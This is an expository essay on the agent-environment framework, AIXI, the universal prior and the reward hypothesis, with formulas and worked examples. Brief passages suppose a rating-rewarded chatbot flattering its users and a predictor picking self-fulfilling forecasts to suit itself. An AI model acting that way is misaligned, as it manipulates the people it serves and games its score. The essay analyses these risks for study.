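# The agent-environment framework as a theory of general intelligence

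## What is the agent-environment framework, and what is claimed for it?

The agent-environment framework describes a task as an exchange of signals between an agent and its environment. The agent is whatever acts, such as an animal, a chess program, or a person at a keyboard. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, which may be as small as a game of tic-tac-toe or as large as the rest of the world. At each step, the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The observation gives some information about the environment's current state, and the reward is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is to get as much reward as it can over time.

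Most people who use the framework work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial, error and reward. They use it as a practical tool. Since 2000, a smaller group of theorists, led by the computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, has used it as the basis for a general account of intelligence in machines, animals or anything else, and this is the use in dispute.

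### The formal version

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the definitions that most of the later argument takes for granted. Actions come from a finite list, say left, right, up and down. What the agent perceives at each step is a pair, an observation and a reward, and the reward is a fraction between 0 and 1. In one of their examples the possible perceptions are (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3), so the agent does best by staying warm. The environment sends the first signal and the two then take turns, which produces a history:

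$$o_1 r_1 a_1\, o_2 r_2 a_2\, o_3 r_3 a_3 \ldots$$

Here $o$ stands for an observation, $r$ for a reward and $a$ for an action. For mathematical purposes the agent is its policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives the probability of each possible next action for every history. The environment is a rule $\mu$ of the same kind, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward:

$$\pi(a_k \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 \ldots o_k r_k) \qquad\qquad \mu(o_k r_k \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 \ldots o_{k-1} r_{k-1} a_{k-1})$$

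Both rules may use the entire history, so an agent can act now on something it observed a thousand steps ago.

It remains to say what doing well means, and time makes this awkward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that spends eighty cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and earns 1.0 from then on. After 100 cycles the steady earner has about 90 and the explorer 36. After 1,000 cycles the totals are about 900 and 936. Which agent is better depends on how much one cares about the long run. The usual remedy is to discount: multiply each reward by a factor such as 0.95 for every step of delay, so that a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.42. But an agent with that discount plans only about twenty cycles ahead, and Legg and Hutter did not want a definition of intelligence with an adjustable dial for patience. They require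 instead that the total reward an environment can ever pay out is at most 1. The value of a policy in an environment is then simply the total reward one can expect it to collect:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

### The Two Coins Game

Their own example, the Two Coins Game, is simple enough to compute in full. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses before the coins settle whether none, one or two will show heads. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, and the guess is its action. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out, and the observation is the number of heads.

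Two fair coins show no heads a quarter of the time, one head half the time and two heads a quarter of the time. That fixes $\mu$ completely:

| Guess | No heads | One head | Two heads | Expected reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4, reward 1 | 1/2, reward 0 | 1/4, reward 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4, reward 0 | 1/2, reward 1 | 1/4, reward 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4, reward 0 | 1/2, reward 0 | 1/4, reward 1 | 1/4 |

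The policy "always guess one head" gives the action 1 a probability of 1 whatever the history. It earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ a round, or fifty dollars in a hundred rounds on average. Guessing at random earns a third. No policy beats a half, because past tosses of fair coins carry no information about the next one. (Strictly, an endless game at a dollar a win breaks the rule that total reward stay within 1. Paying $2^{-k}$ dollars for a right guess in round $k$ repairs this, and the value of always guessing one head over the whole game again comes out at ½.)

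History matters if the coins may be biased. Suppose each coin lands heads with probability 0.8. Two heads then turn up 64 per cent of the time and one head only 32 per cent, so a player who always guesses one head earns an average of 0.32 a round, half of what always guessing two would earn. A policy that counts the results and switches to guessing two will do better in the long run, though it will lose some rounds before it switches.

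### Where it came from

None of this machinery was new in 2007, as Legg and Hutter acknowledged. Control theory has the same structure under different names, with a controller that sends control signals to a "plant", the machine or process to be controlled. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, lists the equivalent terms in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022). In psychology, for example, an organism receives stimuli from its environment and makes responses. Sutton traces reward in the modern sense, a number that arrives at each step and whose sum the agent tries to maximise, to the study of Markov decision processes in optimal control and operations research in the 1960s. In these decision problems, the present state contains everything about the past that bears on the future.

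Reinforcement learning adopted this for cases in which the controller has to learn. In the early 1990s Sutton, Barto and Williams explained the field to control engineers in those terms in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. In some control problems, a system has to follow a set trajectory, and in others it has to optimise some measure of its own behaviour. They placed reinforcement learning in the second group. Sutton and Barto later wrote the field's standard textbook, and its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* proposes that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals, one for the choices, one for the basis of the choices and one for the goal. The chapter adds that the framework may not represent every such problem "usefully", and one of the exercises invites students to look for clear exceptions.

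Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig applied the same framework to artificial intelligence as a whole. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in their textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A designer chooses a performance measure and applies it to the states that the environment passes through, and the agent has no reward channel. An early paper by Hutter, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, cites Russell and Norvig for the framework and calls it the most general one for artificial intelligence. The paper then adds reward so that an agent can learn a goal that nobody has specified in advance.

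In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) wrote that the framework could describe "seemingly any kind of learning or control problem". A year later, *Universal Intelligence* extended the claim to "seemingly any sort of game, challenge, problem or test", given a little imagination. Legg and Hutter support this with examples but do not prove it, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since "problem" and "test" have no formal definition. Just as important, they add that the framework does not specify how an agent or an environment works, and that "it only describes their roles".

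### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

An agent's value is defined for a single environment, but the agent rarely knows which environment it faces. It has only its history, which infinitely many environments could have produced. Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem with an intelligence-test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and then 58. People answer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, which is an application of Occam's razor. A mathematical account of intelligence needs a version of Occam's razor that does not depend on anyone's personal judgment of which formulas are simple.

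Kolmogorov complexity supplies one. The complexity of a string of bits $x$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length, and $U$ is the reference machine, a universal computer chosen as the standard for measuring all programs. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program.

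Two properties of $K$ cause problems later. First, it depends on the reference machine, although switching machines raises the complexity of any string by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. This constant hardly matters for long strings but can dominate the complexity of short ones. Second, no program can compute $K$ in general. One can run all the shorter candidate programs in parallel and lower the estimate whenever one of them prints $x$, but some candidates run forever and no general method identifies them, so there is no general way to tell whether the estimate has reached its minimum.

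An environment $\mu$ has a complexity too, $K(\mu)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. A random environment can be simple, because the rule "heads with probability one half" is short even when a particular run of a million coin flips has no short description. The universal prior gives each computable environment the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s imagined giving a universal computer a series of coin flips as its program. The chance that the flips produce any given program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$.

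A theorem of Solomonoff's gives a reason to trust such a prior. Suppose a computable source $\mu$, unknown to the predictor, generates an endless sequence of bits, and the predictor forecasts each bit using the universal prior, updated on the bits so far. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) reports that the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities, summed over the whole sequence, are at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, the errors must shrink to zero as the sequence continues. The bound is smaller for simpler sources, since they have a lower $K(\mu)$.

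### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, also acts. (The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ, xi, his symbol for the universal prior.) In each cycle AIXI weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it accounts for the history so far. It then looks ahead to some final cycle $m$, imagines every course that events could take, and picks the action that begins the best plan. Write $e$ for a perception, that is, an observation with its reward, and $h$ for the history:

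$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_k + \cdots + r_m)\; \xi(e_k \ldots e_m \mid h,\, a_k \ldots a_m)$$

In the formula, each "max" is a choice the agent will make, each sum averages over what the environment may send back, and ξ supplies the probabilities. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes the same agent but writes out the mixture as a sum over environments, whose weights start in proportion to $2^{-K}$ and change as evidence comes in.

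The Two Coins Game illustrates the learning half of AIXI if we cut its infinite list of hypotheses to two. Suppose the coins are either fair or biased to land heads with probability 0.8, and the program for the biased coins is ten bits longer, so the odds start at 1,024 to 1 for fair coins. Each round that shows two heads multiplies the odds of bias by 0.64/0.25, or 2.56. After seven such rounds in a row, fair coins are still slightly more likely, and "one head" is still the better guess. After the eighth, the odds are about 1.8 to 1 for bias, and the agent switches to guessing two.

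The agent's guesses do not affect the coins, so this game requires no planning. Legg and Hutter also give an example that does, in which an agent stands at the foot of a playground slide. It can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward, and once it has climbed, it can slide down for a much larger one. An agent that looks only one step ahead will always rest, whereas AIXI will climb because the alternating "max" and sum in its formula take later rewards into account.

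*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, explains in what sense AIXI is the best agent. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. But AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. One of Legg and Hutter's stories shows how a more intelligent agent can do worse in a particular case. A man offers a player twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time, and the player gets each note by answering "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "yes", but in this game a thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive, but the sensible player still acted more intelligently, given what there was to know.

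AIXI's defenders offer it as an upper limit on intelligence. No machine could run it, because it depends on $K$, which is uncomputable. Even if $K$ were known, the sum over all futures would take far too much computation.

### Three claims

Those who defend the framework make three claims for it, sometimes within a page of one another, and they need different evidence.

Proponents claim that every task that calls for intelligence can be written as an exchange of actions, observations and rewards. Hutter states without qualification that "every AI problem can be brought into this form". A single task that cannot be written this way would refute the claim.

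The definition claim is that such exchanges are also the best way to understand what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter reach it by collecting psychologists' definitions and condensing what they share into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) finds similar agreement among experts that intelligence is a property agents have when they interact with an environment. But the experts agree on less than the formalism specifies. The same survey quotes Pei Wang, for whom intelligence means adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, a condition that AIXI, with its unlimited computing power, does not meet. Legg and Hutter include goals because nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent with no objective, but this only supports having goals of some kind. They use a single reward number for convenience, as the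 simplest way to convey a goal to something that cannot follow instructions in language. Sutton goes further than Legg and Hutter. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called reinforcement learning "basic AI" and contrasted its aim of understanding one's world with the way large language models mimic people.

The construction claim is that if someone built an agent that maximises reward in a rich enough setting, it would be, or would become, generally intelligent. Sutton accepted roughly this in a discussion that AIhub published, saying "it's not unfair", and the 2021 paper "Reward is enough" proposed it as a hypothesis. Hutter's version concerns AIXI, an agent that nobody can build. He sees strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but he presents his central claim, that it is universally optimal, as something "we expect".

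The coverage claim does little to support the other two. Chess notation, for example, can record every game ever played without explaining how to win one. Yet it is easy to treat support for one claim as support for another. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* opens by saying that most if not all known facets of intelligence can be formulated as the maximisation of some utility, and concludes that it is "therefore, sufficient to study goal-driven AI". But even if these facets can be formulated this way, the formulation might leave out a great deal that one needs to study.

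### Two charges, and three things to charge

One criticism of the framework is that it leaves things out. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis that Hutter supervised, Majeed (2021) calls the history-based version arguably the most general setup, but lists assumptions that might exclude some cases. The agent and the environment must be separate and affect each other only through the channel between them, and any task of interest must have a reward signal that leads to the right behaviour. Legg and Hutter also question where reward belongs. They note that pain arises inside the creature that feels it, and that a more accurate scheme would include a goal system separate from the agent and the environment.

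The other objection is that the framework is too broad. Russell and Norvig noted early on that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that doing so "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". They treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysis, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. Legg and Hutter's definition of a policy is just as broad, since it includes a program that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$ regardless of what it perceives. Their definition of an environment includes one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so that every policy is perfect. Sutton requires an agent to have some autonomy, be sensitive to its input, and purposefully affect its future input, but the formulas contain none of these conditions.

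The charge that the framework fits everything conflicts, if taken literally, with the charge that it leaves something out. Someone who makes both must mean that the framework fits some cases only by dropping what matters about them. The dispute is then about whether it represents those cases "usefully", to use the textbook's word.

The force of either charge depends on whether it is aimed at a framework, a measure or a theory. A framework is a language for stating problems, so it can be convenient or clumsy but cannot be refuted. A measure gives each agent a number. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, for example, adds up an agent's value across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Critics can object that a measure ranks agents oddly or rests on an arbitrary choice, but it cannot be false, because it is a definition. A theory makes claims that can be false.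 In the Two Coins Game, the table of probabilities is part of the framework, and the figure of ½ a round is a measurement. "Most people will notice biased coins within twenty rounds" would be a small piece of theory, and testing some volunteers could show that it is false.

Hutter has used the word "theory" from the start. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he describes AIXI as apparently the "first sound and complete theory" of a universal optimal agent. It is a theory in the mathematician's sense, a body of theorems that follow from definitions, and no experiment could overturn those theorems. Their connection to the world could still turn out to be false. The environments that matter might not be computable, though Legg and Hutter know of no physical evidence for that. Or machines that come closer to AIXI might not be more intelligent by any ordinary standard,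 and no theorem about AIXI rules this out. Sutton's common model could be wrong in a different way, because it specifies what is inside the agent: perception, a fast policy for reacting, a value function that estimates future reward, and a model that predicts what actions will lead to. An experimenter could look for a value function in a rat's brain, for example, and fail to find one.

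## How can prediction, proof and conversation be written as agent problems?

If the agent-environment framework covers every task that requires intelligence, it must cover the tasks that look least like acting in a world. A robot crossing a room obviously fits. Labelling a photograph, predicting the next item in a series, proving a theorem and holding a conversation are harder cases, because the part that requires intelligence seems to happen before any action. The table shows one way to write each of them as an agent problem.

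| Task | Actions | Observations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying an image | A label from a fixed list | The pixels of the next image | 1 if the label matches the answer key, otherwise 0 |
| Predicting a sequence | A probability for the next symbol | The symbol that comes | Higher the closer the probability was to the outcome |
| Proving a theorem | A line of formal proof, or a fresh start | The proof checker's reply | 1 when the checker accepts a complete proof |
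| Holding a conversation | A message | The other person's reply | Whatever the designer chooses, such as a rating |

In tasks that never end, the designer also has to shrink the rewards over time so that their total never exceeds 1, as in the Two Coins Game. Filling in such a table takes a few minutes, but each row requires choices that the task does not determine.

### Images and sequences

An image classifier's label has no effect on which image comes next, so planning is useless and a policy can treat every image separately. Programmers usually train a classifier by giving it the right label for each picture, but an agent that receives only rewards learns nothing from a wrong guess except that this label was wrong. With a thousand possible labels and nothing else to go on, it would need about 500 guesses at the same picture, on average, to find the right one. The designer can fix this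 by including the correct label in the next observation, much as the Two Coins Game shows the player how the coins landed.

Somebody also has to choose how heavily to penalise each mistake, because the photographs don't include that information. A reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one makes calling a wolf a husky just as bad as calling it a teapot. A hospital that uses a classifier to look for tumours will want to penalise a missed tumour more than a false alarm.

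In sequence prediction, the choice of reward changes what the agent needs to know. Take a source of bits that produces a 1 with probability 0.8. If the agent has to name the next bit and earns 1 for being right, its best policy is to say "1" every time, and it would do the same if the true probability were 0.6 or 0.99. To get a probability out of it, the designer can let the agent name a number $q$ between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, say, and pay

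$$1 - (q - x)^2$$

where $x$ is the bit that comes. An agent that answers 1 now expects 0.80 a step, one that answers 0.5 expects 0.75, and one that answers 0.8 expects 0.84, which is the most that any answer can earn.

Legg and Hutter call environments of this sort passive. In their scheme, Solomonoff's predictor is to passive environments what AIXI is to active ones. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, a formal intelligence test for the passive case, already existed when they wrote. Test-takers continue series such as a, d, g, j, and the difficulty of each question is measured by a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test. They mainly criticized it for leaving out interaction, since succeeding in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". So prediction fits their framework, but they regard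 it as too narrow to test intelligence by itself.

### A proof

Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026. One is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Proving a conjecture can be written as an agent problem in which the environment is the proof assistant Lean, loaded with a formal statement of the conjecture. Each action adds a line to the proof or starts it again. Lean returns an error message or a list of what remains to be shown, and the agent receives the reward when nothing remains. Sutton doubts that language models have goals, but in the interview with Patel he said that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that such systems are in some way given that goal.

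Encoding proof as an agent problem in Lean leaves out some of the work of mathematics. Somebody must first pick a conjecture worth proving and translate it into Lean, which cannot check that the translation matches what mathematicians mean. The problem ends when the proof is complete, and the agent gets no extra reward for a proof that people can learn from.

The designer also has to choose whether to reward speed. Nothing in this environment is random, so an agent that submits every possible string of characters, shortest first, will eventually find a proof if one exists. For a proof of a thousand characters drawn from an alphabet of a hundred, this could take $10^{2000}$ attempts. Legg and Hutter's definition of value has no discount for delay, so this agent would earn the same 1 as one that found the proof in three days. To give the two agents different scores, the designer has to add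 a deadline or a reward that shrinks with time.

### A conversation

Conversation readily supplies actions and observations, but no reward. People talk to get directions, settle a quarrel or pass the time, and afterwards they can seldom score how well the conversation went from 0 to 1. A designer might base the reward on the other person's ratings, on whether a customer's problem was solved, or on a judge's verdict in a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. The choice would affect how the agent talks, since ratings give it a reason to flatter and a Turing test gives it a reason to make typing mistakes.

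The framework also has the agent and environment take turns, but real speakers interrupt each other. Legg and Hutter say this isn't a serious restriction, and they seem to be right, because one can divide time into tenths of a second and count silence as an action.

They also describe a way to treat conversation without any reward for talking. Suppose a program has to compress a very large collection of recorded dialogue. Compressing text well is mathematically equivalent to predicting it well, so an extremely good compressor would accurately predict which sentences are likely at each point in a dialogue. A machine fails a Turing test when it produces a sentence that would be unlikely from a human, so extremely good compression implies the ability to pass. Conversational ability can therefore be formulated either as acting for reward or as passive prediction.

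### What the coverage rests on

In all four cases the designer added to the task until it fitted the framework. This is legitimate, and it explains why the coverage claim is so hard to refute, because a designer can always turn a picture, sentence or proof into a string of symbols and invent a score where the task has none. Whether a single number can express every goal is a separate question.

The bare framework allows any rule $\mu$ to govern the environment, but AIXI and the universal prior only cover environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. One task outside this limit shows the agent an endless series of computer programs and rewards it for correctly saying whether each would ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question in general, so no program can compute these rewards either. A quiz with a finite answer key would be computable,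 and so is the Lean environment, which rewards the agent for proving statements, not for judging correctly whether they are true.

Legg and Hutter had practical reasons for allowing only computable environments. Without this restriction there would be uncountably many environments, and some would have no finite description, so nobody could run a test in them on a computer. Most environments would also have too little structure for an agent to learn much. Legg and Hutter also defend the assumption of computability as a claim about the world. They say standard physics contains no law whose probabilities a computer could not calculate to any desired precision. Chaotic systems are hard to compute but not impossible, and a quantum computer can be faster than an ordinary one but cannot calculate anything an ordinary one could not. If physicists did discover an uncomputable process, Legg and Hutter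 expect that a new model of computation would follow, and that one could rebuild the definition on it. Even if that failed, they argue, an agent that copes with a wide range of computable environments would most likely still do well, because computable physics has been so accurate up to now.

Genewein and colleagues mention a dissenting proposal from Roger Penrose, that understanding consciousness may require new physics, perhaps uncomputable and perhaps related to the collapse of the wave function. If Penrose is right, conversation is the encoding most at risk, because its environment contains a human mind. Even then, a computable approximation of a person might be good enough to talk to. A harder problem to get around, this one inside the theory, is that AIXI is itself uncomputable, so if two AIXIs held a conversation, each would face an environment outside the class it considers.

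### Intelligence without a goal

Every encoding so far gives the agent a reward to pursue, but Legg and Hutter concede that intelligence may not need one. They write that an agent could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective, or that it might have no desire to use its intelligence on its environment. They set both cases aside because nobody could observe such intelligence, and add that it would be "of no practical consequence".

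This seems too quick, because a system that has no goals but answers questions well would be useful, and anyone could observe its intelligence by asking it something. The goal in this case belongs to the examiner who marks the answers, not to the system.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) separate intelligence from agency, which the framework joins. They say agency depends on intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who has no affordances but may still be very intelligent. This is a good argument against tying intelligence to action, but it does not show that intelligence can exist without goals, since paralysed people still want things.

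Language models are better candidates. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay *Simulators* (2022) that a model trained only to predict text is more like a set of physical laws than a person. It can produce a kind character or a scheming one, and any goals belong to the characters. Eric Drexler took an engineering approach in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit, could together do whatever a general intelligence could do, including develop new services. No single system would need goals of its own.

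Bengio and colleagues turned the idea into a design called Scientist AI. One component, the world model, generates theories that explain the data and gives each a probability. The other, the inference machine, takes a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$ and returns the probability of $Y$. It keeps no memory between questions. With perfect training, each question would have only one correct output, so the system could not choose an answer based on its effects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that real training will only come close to this.

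The training data also matter, because an ordinary text predictor learns what people would say, including lies. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company says its product is safe. A Scientist AI records that the company said this and separately estimates whether it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that a predictor trained on such records could predict agents, their actions and the consequences without being an agent itself.

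One difficulty is that when people act on a forecast, it becomes one of the causes of what it describes, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail, whereas a forecast of survival might have kept the bank open. Either forecast would have been accurate. A system scored on accuracy could then, in principle, choose whichever forecast suited it, and the environment would change from passive to active. Bengio and colleagues propose to avoid this by asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence.

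Sutton denies that a pure predictor is intelligent. He calls having a goal "the essence of intelligence", and a system without one merely "a behaving system". Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton replied that this does not count as a goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them. He added that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a language model cannot find out whether it has said the right thing. Patel compared the model's early guesses to a child's first attempts at a word, and called the process "very short-horizon RL" (reinforcement learning that looks only a moment ahead).

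Sequence prediction, when encoded as an agent problem, has an action, an observation and a reward at every step, which supports Patel's view. But if Sutton is right that prediction has no goal, then an encoding can supply a reward without supplying a goal. Some tasks that fit the framework would then not involve intelligence as Sutton, the framework's best-known advocate, uses the word. That would make it harder to argue from the coverage claim to the definition claim.

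A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that bacteria have goals, such as finding food, but are not intelligent. Sutton could accept this, since he needs goals only to be necessary for intelligence, not sufficient. The reader's example of intelligence without life is the language model, but whether language models are intelligent is what is in dispute. *On the universal definition of intelligence* takes an intermediate position, defining intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to gain from doing so. It finds that definitions based on prediction explain a great deal, but not how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit. For AIXI, there is a fairly precise answer to how much a predictor needs before it becomes an agent.

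### How much of AIXI is prediction?

In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced AIXI's search through possible futures with a second prediction problem. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ, and adds a mixture of policies, ζ, with which it predicts its own future actions from its past ones. For each action $a$ now open to it, it estimates the reward it would collect by taking that action and then carrying on as it expects itself to. If $Q$ stands for this estimate and $h$ for the history, the choice is

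$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

This formula has a "max" only at the present step, whereas AIXI's has one at every future step too. The chosen action is at least as good, by the agent's own estimates, as what the self-model expected. The action is added to the history, the self-model learns from it, and the next estimate is based on better behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan similarly, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

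Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's. The proof assumes, roughly, that one atypical action would not put the agent in situations it handles much worse than usual. In their experiments, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI beat a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied in two.

Suppose the playground slide is taller, so the agent has to climb two steps without reward before it can slide, and its self-model wrongly predicts that it would climb back down after the first. The first step then looks worthless, so the agent stays at the bottom and never gets evidence against the false prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs a counterexample, with a computable environment and a deliberately unfavourable reference machine, in which Self-AIXI does not converge to AIXI.

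Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repaired the result by having the agent occasionally act at random. An agent that reaches the first step by accident will find that the next one brings reward, and its self-model will come to predict that the agent climbs. Self-AIXI then comes close to optimal without the extra assumption, falling slightly short because of the random actions.

Kim and Lee also removed the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts only the return of each available action, which is the discounted total of the rewards over the next $H$ steps. Apart from its random moves, it takes the action with the highest predicted return. An action's return is known only $H$ steps later, so AIQI learns from actions at least that old. Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value and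 stays there. No deterministic agent, AIXI included, can guarantee this for every margin below a quarter.

The proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true pattern of returns that its own behaviour will produce. Having no model of its environment also puts AIQI at a disadvantage when it has to learn from another agent's history. It learns how well actions turned out given what that agent did next, which may be a poor guide to what AIQI itself could achieve. AIXI, by contrast, can learn to act optimally from such a history whenever any policy could.

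Genewein and colleagues cite both results for the view that most of AIXI's "heavy lifting" could in principle move into the predictor. That would leave only a reward to predict and a step that picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Ortega's *Universal AI as Imitation* proposes removing these too. Its agent learns a mixture of programs that generate whole histories of actions and observations, and it acts by sampling from the mixture's predictions. For this to work, the agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. For example, an apprentice may have noticed that doctors prescribe a certain drug only to patients with an infection. If the apprentice then prescribes the drug at random, they shouldn't conclude that the patient is infected.

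These results support Bengio and colleagues to some extent. If most of an agent's ability comes from its predictions, one could keep the predictions and leave out the "max". But the "max" would be just as easy to put back. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding in the results. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise says that its guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor inside an agentic system.

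Sutton could also reply that AIQI, unlike a predictor of other people's text, learns from the rewards that follow its own actions, which is what he means by experience. The theorems about AIQI therefore have little bearing on language models that have only learned to predict text. Genewein and colleagues see some theoretical support for building a general agent on top of such a model by adding planning and decision-making, but they call the arguments incomplete.

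Whichever side is right, the four tasks fit the framework. This is useful because an encoding defines success precisely enough for anyone to score it, and theorems about agents in general then apply to the task if their conditions hold. But an encoding may not preserve what made the task hard. For example, one could encode the Aaronson–Ambainis problem with two actions, "prove it" and "wait", and an environment whose program contains the finished proof and prints it when the agent chooses "prove it". The formalism permits this environment, and an agent that chooses at random would soon solve it. A mathematician would object that the environment, not the agent, had supplied the proof. The framework provides no way to identify this as a bad encoding, because it describes only the roles of agent and environment and leaves the designer to decide where to draw the boundary between them.

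## Can one reward number stand for every goal?

Every encoding in the previous section needed a reward, and each time the designer found one. Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If the hypothesis is right, it will always be possible to find a suitable reward.

The coverage claim depends on this hypothesis because an agent in the framework learns what is happening from its observations, but learns what to aim for only from its reward. If somebody wants something that no single number can represent, the task of getting it for them doesn't fit the framework, even if the actions and observations are easy to list.

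The theorems behind published verdicts on the reward hypothesis are compatible, though the verdicts sound contradictory. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate titled a workshop paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, whereas *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the hypothesis "axiomatically settled". The theorems rest on different assumptions about what a reward may depend on and what it must do to count as capturing a goal.

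### Jazz in one room, folk in the other

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine Alice, who wants a task done, and Bob, a learning agent who does whatever earns the most reward. Alice has to translate her task into rewards for Bob. She can describe the task by listing the policies she would accept, or by ranking policies, perhaps picking out a few as excellent and a few as disastrous. She can also rank trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. This lets her ask Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to get to a halfway point within twenty.

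Alice's rewards may depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. These are called Markov rewards, and most reinforcement learning uses them. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can capture.

Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between a kitchen and a hall and plays either jazz or folk in each. Its owner wants different music in the two rooms but doesn't mind which goes where. Write $K_J$ for the reward for playing jazz in the kitchen, $H_F$ for folk in the hall, and so on. The robot has four simple policies:

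| Kitchen | Hall | Reward per round trip | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | Folk | $K_J + H_F$ | Yes |
| Folk | Jazz | $K_F + H_J$ | Yes |
| Jazz | Jazz | $K_J + H_J$ | No |
| Folk | Folk | $K_F + H_F$ | No |

The two acceptable policies together earn $K_J + K_F + H_J + H_F$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. But if each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would earn more in total, so no choice of the four numbers works. Any rewards that make both acceptable policies optimal also make the other two optimal. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks both hall rewards by the same factor.

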